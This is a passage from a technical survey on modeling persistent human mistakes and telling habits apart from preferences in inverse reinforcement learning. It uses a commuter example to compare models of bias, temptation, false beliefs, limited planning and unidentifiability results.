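Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not adapt by reasoning about their partner in this way. Some may hardly adapt at all. A person who starts the same recipe every time, whatever the AI does, behaves like a level-0 cook. The level-2 agent trained only with cooks who adapt and learned to lead them, so it may keep trying to lead someone who will never follow.

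## Which other models treat human error as systematic?

In the BPD, a persistent mistake comes from a random draw, and GAMMA reproduces whatever habits its recordings contain. Neither explains why a person makes the mistake. In other models, mistakes have a specific cause, such as temptation, a false belief or too little planning. Knowing the cause can help an observer predict what mistakes the same person will make in a new place.

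Suppose the commuter has taken route A four mornings in a row. Route A takes seven minutes, heads straight toward the office, and runs past the railway station and through a park. Route B takes only five minutes, but it starts in the wrong direction, passes a doughnut shop and crosses a busy road at a traffic light. The company then moves to a part of town where the commuter has never walked, and where one route is again quicker than the other. The exact BPD doesn't relate the new corners to the old ones, so it predicts the same behavior there as it would for a stranger. Most of the models below carry something over to the new streets, but they differ in what they carry over.

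### Biases as changes to one equation

A perfect planner can find the best route by working out the value V of every corner, starting from the office:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) represent a range of known biases by changing one part of this equation at a time. The table lists some of these biases, with an example of how each might affect a commuter.

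| Part changed | Bias | Possible effect on a commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes takes a slower route at random |
| Probabilities, raised to a power n and rescaled | Illusion of control | With n = 3, treats a 70% chance of a green light as 93% |
| Rewards | Loss aversion | Avoids a quick route that occasionally makes them late |
| Sum of present and future reward | Duration neglect | Judges a walk by its best moment |
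| Discount factor γ | Short-sightedness | Ignores what lies beyond the next few corners |

The bias stays the same wherever the person goes, so an observer can apply it to a new map. Past mistakes are useful only because they reveal which bias the person has and how strong it is. Once the observer knows both, the person's earlier routes add nothing to the prediction.

### Temptation and false beliefs

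Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled people who give in to temptation. They used *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. Unlike a constant discount factor, this can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer. The value of an action is

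$$U_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1 + kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[U_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

and the person chooses it with probability proportional to $\exp\{\beta U_0(s,a)\}$. The next action a′ is the person's guess about their own future behavior. A *naive* person assumes that they will weigh rewards later as they do now. A *sophisticated* person knows that each later choice will start again from d = 0.

Suppose k is 1 per minute, getting to a meeting on time is worth 10 points and a doughnut is worth 4, but the queue at the doughnut shop makes the commuter late. The shop is on route B, three minutes from home and two minutes from the meeting. At home, the meeting is worth 10/6, or 1.7, by route B and the doughnut is worth 4/4, or 1, so a naive commuter sets out on B, intending to go past the shop. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the meeting only 10/3, or 3.3, so the commuter goes in and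 is late. A sophisticated commuter foresees this at home and takes route A, by which the meeting is worth 10/8, or 1.25.

In that case, the commuter takes the detour to avoid another mistake, and directions to route B would make them late. At the new office, the model predicts similar detours only around tempting shops.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that uses a person's movements to infer their tastes, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, a figure on a map ate at a doughnut store twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café that avoided a doughnut store. The program gave a 59% probability that the figure preferred the café, whereas a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same maps, 54% thought the figure preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to strongly support the program's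 inference. The test also measures only how people explain someone else's detour, so it doesn't show why people take detours themselves.

The same program represents beliefs as probabilities that the person updates by Bayes' rule. For example, route B might have been closed for repairs when the commuter started the job, and the commuter may think it still is. Walking there would correct the belief, but the commuter always takes route A and so never finds out that route B is open. This belief is irrelevant at the new office, so the model predicts the quick route there. When 71 people explained two of the figure's detours without knowing how well informed it was, they mentioned tastes and false beliefs more often than temptation.

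### A wrong model of how the world works

A person can also be wrong about a rule rather than a particular street. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people choose nearly optimally for the world as they imagine it. They keep the soft values of the maximum-entropy policy but compute them with the person's own beliefs about what each action does, written $T_{\text{int}}$:

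$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_{\text{int}}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Suppose route B has four minutes of walking and a one-minute wait at the traffic light, but the commuter believes that such lights take four minutes. Route B then seems to take eight minutes, one more than route A. If each minute loses one point, β is 1 and there is no discounting, Boltzmann rationality gives route A a probability of 12% with the true waiting time and 73% with the false belief. At the new office, this commuter will tend to avoid any route with a light unless it saves more than four minutes of walking.

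To estimate the beliefs, Reddy and colleagues record people doing tasks with known rewards. They search for beliefs that make the recorded actions likely and penalize values that don't satisfy the equation. They need several tasks with different goals, so that the same beliefs have to explain people's actions in all of them. With only one task, the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behavior.

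They tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that inferred from each key press what the player expected to happen and chose the action that came closest to producing it. The players' rate of successful landings rose significantly, and they crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

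This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that they caused the crashes, because the assistant also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30% and the study didn't include another kind of assistant that slowed the spacecraft. The method found the same beliefs for each player, so it identified a shared misconception rather than personal mistakes like those of the chess players.

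If the commuter actually avoids route B for another reason, telling them that the light is quick won't help. The method also assumes that beliefs don't change, although someone who tried route B once might notice the short wait. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the opposite assumption about a person's estimates $\hat R_t$ of the true reward $R^*$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \big|\hat R_t(a) - R^*(a)\big| \le f(T)$$

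A commuter who overestimates the cost of route B by three points every morning has a total error of 3T after T mornings. If the limit f(T) grows more slowly than T, the total error will eventually exceed it, so this model rules out misjudgments that never shrink.

### Too little planning

Route B starts in the wrong direction, so a person has to think several corners ahead to see that it is quicker. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of planning as a hidden quantity. At each step, person i draws a budget b from their own distribution $p_i$ and plans until the budget runs out:

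$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi_b(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy produced by planning with budget b. The method requires a planner that can stop at any time and still give an answer, so that one long run also gives the answers for every shorter budget.

A person's budget varies from step to step, but is always drawn from the same distribution. Suppose half of all commuters think far enough ahead to discover route B on 90% of mornings, and the other half on only 10%. A new commuter has a 50% chance of taking route A. After four mornings on A, the odds are 6,561 to 1 that they are in the group that seldom thinks far ahead, and their chance of taking A on the fifth morning rises to 90%. Their chance of missing the quick route to the new office is also 90% if that route is equally hard to find.

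Jacob and colleagues first tested the method in mazes, with simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of the agents' actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The agents planned exactly as the method assumes, so the result mostly shows that the inference works.

The gains with real people were tiny. In chess, inferring a budget for each range of player ratings gave 44.17% accuracy, compared with 43.77% for a model that adjusted how far the search departs from a first guess and 42.06% for a network that imitated people without searching. In a language game, one player described a color and another had to pick it out from three. Inferring how many rounds of reasoning the speaker had done about the listener gave 84.0% accuracy with players grouped by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. With games grouped by difficulty, it was slightly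 less accurate than the Boltzmann model (82.7% against 83.5%).

The inferred budgets were more informative than the accuracy figures. They were larger for stronger chess players and in games with more time. But the researchers fitted them to groups, so the tests with people don't show whether an individual has a stable budget that carries over between tasks.

### Different quick routes at the new office

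No number of further mornings on route A would show whether temptation, a belief about traffic lights or shallow planning is responsible, because route B has all three of the doughnut shop, the light and the unpromising start. Observing choices about a quick route with only one of these features would. The table shows the route each model makes more likely at the new office.

| Assumed cause | Quick route passes a doughnut shop | Quick route has a traffic light | Quick route starts in the wrong direction |
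|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen temptation | Slow | Quick | Quick |
| Belief that lights are slow | Quick | Slow | Quick |
| Shallow planning | Quick | Quick | Slow |
| Exact BPD | Same as for a stranger | Same as for a stranger | Same as for a stranger |

If the commuter takes the slow route in all three cases, an observer has to consider a mixture of causes or another cause, perhaps a liking for long walks.

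### Sticking to a plan or a routine

A person may also keep going the wrong way because they have stopped thinking about the route. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model someone who plans part of the way, carries out the plan and then plans again. At each step, the simulated person does one of two things:

1. If the current plan covers this situation, they take its next action without further thought.
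2. If the plan has run out or something unexpected has happened, they draw a random search budget, search for a promising place to go next and add the steps to their plan.

The search is also random. It explores a state s next with probability proportional to $\exp\{-f(s)/\nu\}$, where f(s) is the path cost to s plus a rough estimate of the distance remaining, and ν sets the amount of randomness.

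The plan makes errors consistent within a walk. Suppose six side streets lead from route A to route B, and Boltzmann rationality gives the commuter a 30% chance of turning at each one. The commuter would then stay on A to the end only 12% of the time. A commuter who plans to stay on A passes all six unless the plan ends or roadworks block the way. But the simulated commuter makes a new plan the next morning, so four mornings on A don't make a fifth more likely unless the observer also infers how far or how carefully this commuter plans. On the way to the new office, the model predicts that the commuter will follow streets that look promising early on, even if they turn out to be slow.

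Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the model to guess goals. In one of their mazes, a figure picks up a key, which fits with going for the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. Eight people and the algorithm all switched their guess to blue. A rival method kept favoring yellow because it assumes Boltzmann rationality, which treats turning back as ordinary noise. Across ten such sequences, the algorithm's guesses correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the rival method.

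The researchers also had five people carry out tasks. Given the first three quarters of each sequence, the algorithm identified the right goal 79% of the time when there were three candidates and 73% when there were five. Both results are far above chance, but they don't show that people stick to plans as the model assumes.

An algorithm can be much less accurate when it assumes the wrong kind of planning. In a task where simulated people stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when they used a cruder estimate of the remaining distance than the algorithm assumed. The paper attributes part of the drop to the cruder estimate making their behavior more random.

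*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a later version of this model. The simulated person does a limited search at every step and then chooses one action by the Boltzmann rule, instead of committing to a sequence of actions as in the earlier version. Each search starts from the previous estimates of the actions' values, so a misjudgment can last until a later search corrects it.

Routines can last much longer than plans. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models a person who can choose familiar routines, such as walking to the railway station, as well as single steps. The person chooses routine o with probability proportional to $\exp\{\beta Q(s,o)\}$ and then carries it out. If the commuter has always known the way to the station, route A may be that routine plus a short walk. The model would then predict that the commuter will also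 go past the station to get to the new office, provided that it is roughly on the way. If the commuter has no such routine, an observer might invent one to explain each detour.

Cundy and Filan tested this model on many real players of Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on links. They gave their simulated player routines for reaching popular pages such as "Europe". The model had to pick the player's target over another page equally far from the current one, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding the routines raised accuracy from 62% to 66%. The best fit used about 150 routines, but it gave the same ones to every player, so it captured common landmarks rather than personal habits.

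### A rationality coefficient that varies

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets β depend on the state. The probability of a trajectory becomes

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big\{\sum_t \beta(s_t)\,R(s_t)\Big\}, \qquad \beta(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

where φ(s) lists features of the state and the weights w stay fixed for each person. This looks like a model of carelessness, but it can also predict a specific mistake. Suppose each minute costs one point, and β is 1 everywhere except in the park, where it is 0.5. Six of the seven minutes on route A are in the park, so its sum is −4, compared with −5 for route B. The model gives route A a probability of 73%, and at the new office it would favor routes through parks.

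The same calculation describes an attentive commuter who minds a minute in the park half as much as a minute on the street. To separate the two cases, the paper assumes that several people share one reward and differ only in their weights, and it acknowledges that the method can't generalize from one person's data. If people differ in what they want, the model will incorrectly represent those differences as differences in rationality.

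In the paper's only test, on a small grid, the method recovered the reward and the weights from trajectories the model had generated. Lerner, the paper's author, planned to compare the method's predictions with the BPD's on human play in Overcooked but didn't run the experiment.

Horter and colleagues instead set β for each judgment by

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\{-k(\theta - D)\}}$$

where D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the judgment reflects a cognitive bias, and k and θ are constants. They built a training set in which three out of four simulated judgments favored a biased answer. A language model trained on it with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time, compared with 67.6% with a varying β.

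The method depends on the judging model recognizing the bias behind an error. For the 21 kinds of bias that it detected with over 85% accuracy, the varying β raised the rate of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points. For four kinds that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

### Learning the bias from data

An observer who assumes the wrong cause for a person's mistakes can badly misjudge what that person wants. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse estimates of the reward than ignoring the person's behavior. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still gave better estimates than assuming noise.

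A bias can even help the observer infer a person's preferences, if the observer models it correctly. In one driving example, a far-sighted driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who misses a deadline after underestimating how long a paper will take. An AI that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. They therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Their method trains a neural network to turn a map and a reward into a policy, as the person does:

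$$\pi = f_\theta(\text{map}, R)$$

If the rewards are known for some maps, the network first learns to reproduce the person's policies on those maps. On a new map, the method holds the network fixed and adjusts a guess at the reward until the network's policy matches the person's. A second version, which needs no known rewards, first trains the network on a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person.

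The person's way of planning stays fixed. A network trained on walks in many neighborhoods could take the map of the new office as input and predict a detour without anyone specifying its cause. The network would fail if the commuter's habit applied to only one street, or if people plan differently in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues think likely.

They tested the method only on simulated people, in small grids where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The 12 kinds of person included hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and people who were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Half of the kinds also chose with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an AI earned by planning for the reward it had inferred.

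| Method | All 12 kinds | Perfect planners | Boltzmann-rational people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behavior | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network trained on perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Exact planning equations, no learning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

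Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming either perfect planning or Boltzmann rationality. The paper nevertheless concludes that the loss from replacing exact equations with a network is much larger than this benefit. That is true for people who act without noise: the exact equations earned at least 96% with five of the six noiseless kinds of people, even though four of those five were biased. But the equations failed almost completely with some of the noisy kinds, so the learned planner is safer when the observer doesn't know how noisy the person is.

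The second version also depends heavily on starting from a perfect planner. Without that step, the network and the inferred rewards together predicted perfect planners' moves on changed maps with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the full method, but an AI that planned for those rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum.

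## Can a persistent mistake be told apart from an unusual preference?

So far, the observer has known what the commuter wants. An observer who doesn't know whether the commuter cares about travel time or about a bakery on route A must treat four mornings on A as evidence about both the commuter's habits and their goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out a reward function from behavior, and Laidlaw and Dragan point out that the BPD could be used for it. The BPD gives the probability of any behavior under a given reward, so an observer can apply Bayes' rule to get the probability of a reward given the behavior.

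### The likelihood of a reward

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists and computer scientists separately arrived at much the same standard method. For each candidate reward, the observer computes one random policy, such as the maximum-entropy policy, and multiplies together the probabilities it gives to the recorded actions. With the BPD, the observer has to average that product over all the policies the person might have drawn:

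$$P(\tau \mid R) = C(\tau)\int \frac{\mu(\pi)\exp\{\beta J_R(\pi)\}}{Z(R)}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,d\pi, \qquad Z(R) = \int \mu(\pi)\exp\{\beta J_R(\pi)\}\,d\pi$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π under reward R, and C(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the starting state and the world's transitions, which are the same for every reward. Z(R) is the constant that makes the policies' probabilities sum to one.

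Z(R) cancels when the reward is fixed, but it differs between rewards, and an observer who ignored it would favor any reward that scores every policy highly. Suppose we add g points to every morning's reward, whichever route the commuter takes. With $\beta g = 0.2$ and a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplies exp(βJ) by about 7.4 for every policy without changing how the commuter should act. Z(R) rises by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the increase. But to compute Z(R) exactly, the observer would have to integrate over all possible policies for each candidate reward.

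With a short list of candidate rewards, the observer could avoid this problem. The likelihood of a whole game equals the product of the BPD's step-by-step predictions, each conditioned on the actions before it, and these predictions already include the effect of Z(R). The observer could train a separate BPD and transformer for each reward and see which reward gives the recorded game the highest probability. In Overcooked, that would take about 50 million simulated steps per reward. Small errors would also add up. If one transformer's log-probabilities were too low by 0.01 per step, the likelihood ratio would be off by a factor of about 160,000 after 1,200 steps.

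When the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ, the observer could instead improve the weights gradually. Let F(π) be the discounted total of each feature that a policy is expected to produce. Differentiating the log-likelihood gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau \mid \theta) = \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p(\pi \mid \tau, \theta)}[F(\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p(\pi \mid \theta)}[F(\pi)]\Big)$$

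In words, the observer compares the feature totals expected after seeing the behavior with those expected before. If the observer starts by assuming that B is better, seeing four mornings on A raises the expected discounted total of mornings on A from 3.4 to 7.9, so the reward for A should go up. The standard method that Rawat and Rust describe makes a similar comparison, but uses the recorded totals instead of the totals expected after seeing the behavior. The formula no longer contains Z(R), but the network would need further training after every change in the weights, because each change alters the distribution of policies.

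### Four mornings and two hypotheses

We can calculate everything exactly for the commuter. Suppose the observer considers only two hypotheses, that route A is better for the commuter by g points, perhaps because of the bakery, or that route B is better by g points. The other settings are as before, with α = 1.

Under Boltzmann rationality, the commuter takes A with probability 0.55 if A is better and 0.45 if B is better. Each morning on A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Four mornings on A multiply the odds by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2.

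Under the BPD, the density of p, the chance of taking A, is proportional to $e^{2p}$ if A is better and $e^{-2p}$ if B is better. The probability of taking A on all four mornings is the average of $p^4$, which is 0.343 if A is better and 0.091 if B is better. The likelihood ratio is about 3.8.

| Mornings on A in a row | Likelihood ratio for "A is better", independent errors | Likelihood ratio for "A is better", BPD |
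|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 55 | 6.2 |
| As the streak grows | No limit | Approaches 7.4 |

The BPD treats the first few mornings as stronger evidence because it assumes that the commuter considered the losses on all future mornings when choosing a policy. Later mornings add little evidence. After four mornings on A, the BPD's probability that the commuter takes A on the fifth is 0.87 if A is better and 0.79 if B is better, so another morning on A multiplies the odds that A is better by only 1.10.

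No streak can push the BPD's ratio above $e^2$, or about 7.4. A longer streak only brings the observer closer to knowing that the commuter's policy is always to take A. If the observer knew this policy, further watching would add nothing, and the ratio would depend only on how likely a person is to draw the policy under each hypothesis. If A is better, always taking A loses nothing. If B is better, it lowers βJ by 2, which makes the policy $e^2$ times less likely. (Z(R) is the same for both hypotheses here because they mirror each other.)

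Starting from even odds, an observer who assumes independent errors would be 98% sure after 20 mornings that the commuter prefers A. With the BPD, the observer would be 86% sure and could never get past 88%. The BPD treats a habit as a single draw of a policy, however often the commuter acts on it. More mornings on A therefore show more clearly which policy was drawn, but that one draw is only limited evidence of what the commuter prefers.

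Stronger evidence has to come from other draws. If three commuters are known to want the same thing, have independent habits and all always take A, the limit rises to $e^6$, or about 400. Another choice by the same commuter, such as the route home, would also help if it involved the same trade-off. But splitting the same mornings into rainy and dry ones wouldn't raise the limit, because each kind would have only half the stakes.

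The limit also grows with the total loss from a bad habit. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that loss ten times larger and raises the limit from $e^2$ to $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Four mornings on A would then favor "A is better" by about 5,500 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1 under independent errors. An observer using the BPD would therefore be much more likely to mistake a bad habit for a preference than one using Boltzmann rationality. The BPD assumes that hardly anyone would settle into a habit with such large losses, which is doubtful for someone who never added them up.

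### Any behavior fits any preference

These calculations assume that the BPD correctly describes how people turn goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They call the process that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. The planner contains all of a person's skill, biases and habits, and the observer sees only the resulting policy.

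They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, since a planner can simply ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. So even a complete record of what a person would do in every state doesn't rule out any reward at all. For a commuter who always takes A, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

| What the commuter wants | How the commuter chooses |
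|---|---|
| A short walk | Follows an old habit |
| Route A | Does what they want |
| To avoid route A | Does the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Takes A regardless |

Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Once a program describes the policy, adding "and this is exactly what the person wants" takes very little extra code. A realistic account would be much longer because it would have to specify every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The simplest explanations therefore include absurd ones like the last three in the table.

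Their argument that realistic accounts are complicated is informal, and they present it as a conjecture. But another part of their result doesn't depend on it. If a planner and a reward fit someone's behavior, so does the opposite reward combined with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. Reversing both adds only a few lines of code, so comparing the simplicity of the two explanations can't distinguish a person who wants something from one who hates it and always fails to avoid it.

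The BPD has the same symmetry. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves exp(βJ) unchanged, so no behavior could distinguish the two versions. A modeler who makes β positive assumes that people tend to act in their own interest. This is very reasonable, but the modeler didn't learn it from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a *normative assumption*. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational.

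In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu and colleagues fix the planner and look for a reward that fits the person's behavior, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann fix the reward and look for a planner. Yu and colleagues prove that when an AI maximizes the official score, any fixed policy of the person is an equilibrium strategy for some hidden reward. This means the person couldn't get more of that hidden reward by changing their policy while the AI's stays the same.

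In the proof, the person also gets a bonus for randomness, as with the maximum-entropy policy. Suppose a commuter takes A with probability 0.8 every morning. This policy is optimal if the reward for A is higher than the reward for B by (1/β) log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39/β. The reward for A can be any number. In general, we can choose any reward for the most likely action in each state and then calculate the others, so infinitely many hidden rewards fit the same policy.

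Yu and colleagues use the lemma to justify generating practice partners from hidden rewards, a use in which only the partner's behavior matters. The lemma is a problem for an observer who wants to help a person, because it means any fixed habit could be a preference.

### Known rewards and new surroundings

Observers can better tell a mistake from a preference by adding assumptions or collecting other kinds of evidence. In some tasks, the reward is fairly clear. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that the server wants to win the game. They could then use the players' choices of where to serve to infer what the players believed about their chances. Similarly, an observer could record a person's mistakes in games with a known score and use them to interpret that person's behavior elsewhere, as some of the learned planners do.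 This works only if the mistakes carry over, which the exact BPD gives little reason to expect.

Knowing the reward for one action in each state is sometimes enough to work out the others. In research on serial fiction, which Rawat and Rust also discuss, readers can always stop reading. The researchers assume that stopping is worth zero, which lets them work out how much readers value the next chapter. But if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the readers' behavior perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions about what would happen under new conditions.

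Observing someone in different surroundings also helps. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 result that two environments are enough to determine a person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes in the two. The observer might wait until the bakery moves to route B. A commuter who goes for the bread should then switch routes, while one with a habit probably won't. New neighborhoods would also help under the BPD, because each new choice of route gives the observer a separate draw.

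Armstrong and Mindermann object that no number of environments is enough if the planner is completely unknown. The 2021 result assumes that the observer knows how the person plans. Without that assumption, a commuter who stays on route A after the bakery moves might have started to love the route that day. Few people would take this explanation seriously, but the observer needs an assumption to rule it out.

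### Testing for a bias by intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which the observer knows neither how good the options are nor how accurately the person perceives the results. The simulated people repeatedly choose among options with unknown success rates and learn from the results, which some of them misperceive. If a person always notices a success but takes 40% of failures for successes, an option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 70% of the time. This person behaves exactly like someone who perceives results accurately and whose option succeeds 70% of the time.

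An observer who sees only the choices can never tell these two people apart. When Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on thousands of simulated records of each kind, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who could also see the real results gradually learned which person was which. This supports using tasks with known rewards.

They also found that an intervention could reveal *confirmation bias*, in which people who expect an option to succeed tend to dismiss its failures. The observer makes a favored option fail repeatedly. Someone without the bias soon gives up on it, while someone with the bias keeps choosing it. After 16 forced failures, an observer who started with even odds could identify the right type about 95% of the time from the next choice alone. It took 27 rounds when the observer couldn't force the choices and had to wait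 for the person to pick the option.

The same test can fail completely for a bias that doesn't depend on what the person expects. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias. They did not test the method with people, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that nobody should deceive users with fabricated results. The method might also struggle with the commuter's habit. Someone who keeps taking A despite bad mornings may be dismissing them, may have stopped thinking about the route, or may like the bakery enough to put up with the bad mornings.

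### Asking people what they want

The observer could ask the commuter. An answer like "I'd love to get there faster, I just always go this way" would be much better evidence of a habit than watching the commuter take route A for another week. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases. Answering is also behavior, so the observer still has to assume something about how people's answers relate to what they want. For everyday questions about walking to work, it seems safe enough to assume that people mostly tell the truth.

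What people say they value may not match how they act when their goals conflict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* examines this in language models instead of people. The language models took on 24 personas, completed 15 standard tests of their preferences, and played three games in which personal gain could conflict with the interests of others or the environment. The test results did not consistently predict choices in the games, but models of decision-making fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

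The fitted models include a tendency to repeat the previous action, alongside limited planning and random lapses. Repetition can count as a habit instead of a preference, but only because the researchers assumed a particular form for the habit. The results don't show how well people's answers predict their habits, since a language model may follow a persona more closely in a questionnaire than in a game for reasons that don't apply to people.

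### Limits on how wrong people can be

An observer can also assume that people's mistakes are not too large. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) considers an observer who watches one perfect expert and several imperfect ones, and knows an upper limit on how much return each imperfect expert loses. Suppose a perfect colleague takes route B, while the commuter always takes A and is known to lose at most one point in total. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking A loses ten times the daily difference between the routes, so the observer learns from the commuter's mistake that B is better by at most 0.1 points per morning. But it is hard to see how the observer would know this limit, or know that the colleague is perfect, without already knowing something about the reward.

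*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead gives each person i a private error $\epsilon_i$ in how they perceive a shared reward, along with a separate level of randomness, so the person acts as if the reward were $r + \epsilon_i$. Like the BPD, this can represent lasting differences between people. But one person's behavior depends only on the sum, so the observer can't tell a two-point error from a real preference worth two points. Comparing people helps only if they want the same thing and their errors tend to cancel out. For example, if everyone in town overrates route A, the observer will mistake that shared error for a real preference.

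### Can a fitted β make up for a bias?

A simpler approach is to keep Boltzmann rationality and estimate β for each person. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works when people have systematic biases. Their simulated people moved around small grids where the color of each square determined its reward. The researchers first estimated β from five demonstrations for each of four known rewards. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more demonstrations. They compared this with leaving β at 1 and with a method that was given the exact bias.

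Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who judged an experience by its most intense moment. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than knowing the exact bias.

Ghosal and colleagues found several reasons for the failures. For optimistic people, the best value of β varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value estimated on known rewards didn't carry over well. When the optimism or pessimism was extreme, no combination of reward and β came close to matching the behavior. For extremely short-sighted people, Boltzmann rationality could match the behavior almost perfectly, but many different rewards matched it about equally well. The method that knew the exact bias still did better, so the behavior contained information that the fitted model missed.

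They also found that setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. If the commuter really prefers B but takes A four times out of habit, an observer who assumes that βg is 0.2 will favor the wrong hypothesis by 2.2 to 1, while one who assumes that βg is 1 will favor it by 55 to 1. Lowering β therefore limits how much a repeated mistake misleads the observer, but it also weakens the evidence from everything else the person does. If a commuter took the slower route every time during calibration, the observer would set β to zero and could learn nothing about the commuter's preferences from later choices.

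Seven people also took part in a study, giving demonstrations with slippery controls and choosing between pairs of routes. Fitting β improved reward inference from the demonstrations and did not worsen it from the choices, which people made almost perfectly. People first had to pursue known rewards, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge will be difficult to arrange in some settings.

### How accurate does the human model need to be?

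*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a slightly wrong model of people can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. When actions can vary continuously, this can happen even if a person's real behavior is as close as we like to the observer's model in every state and under every reward. The example behind this result is artificial, because it changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

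Under an extra condition, they prove a more encouraging result. Let θ* be the reward weights that an observer with the right model would infer, and θ̃ the weights inferred with the assumed model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

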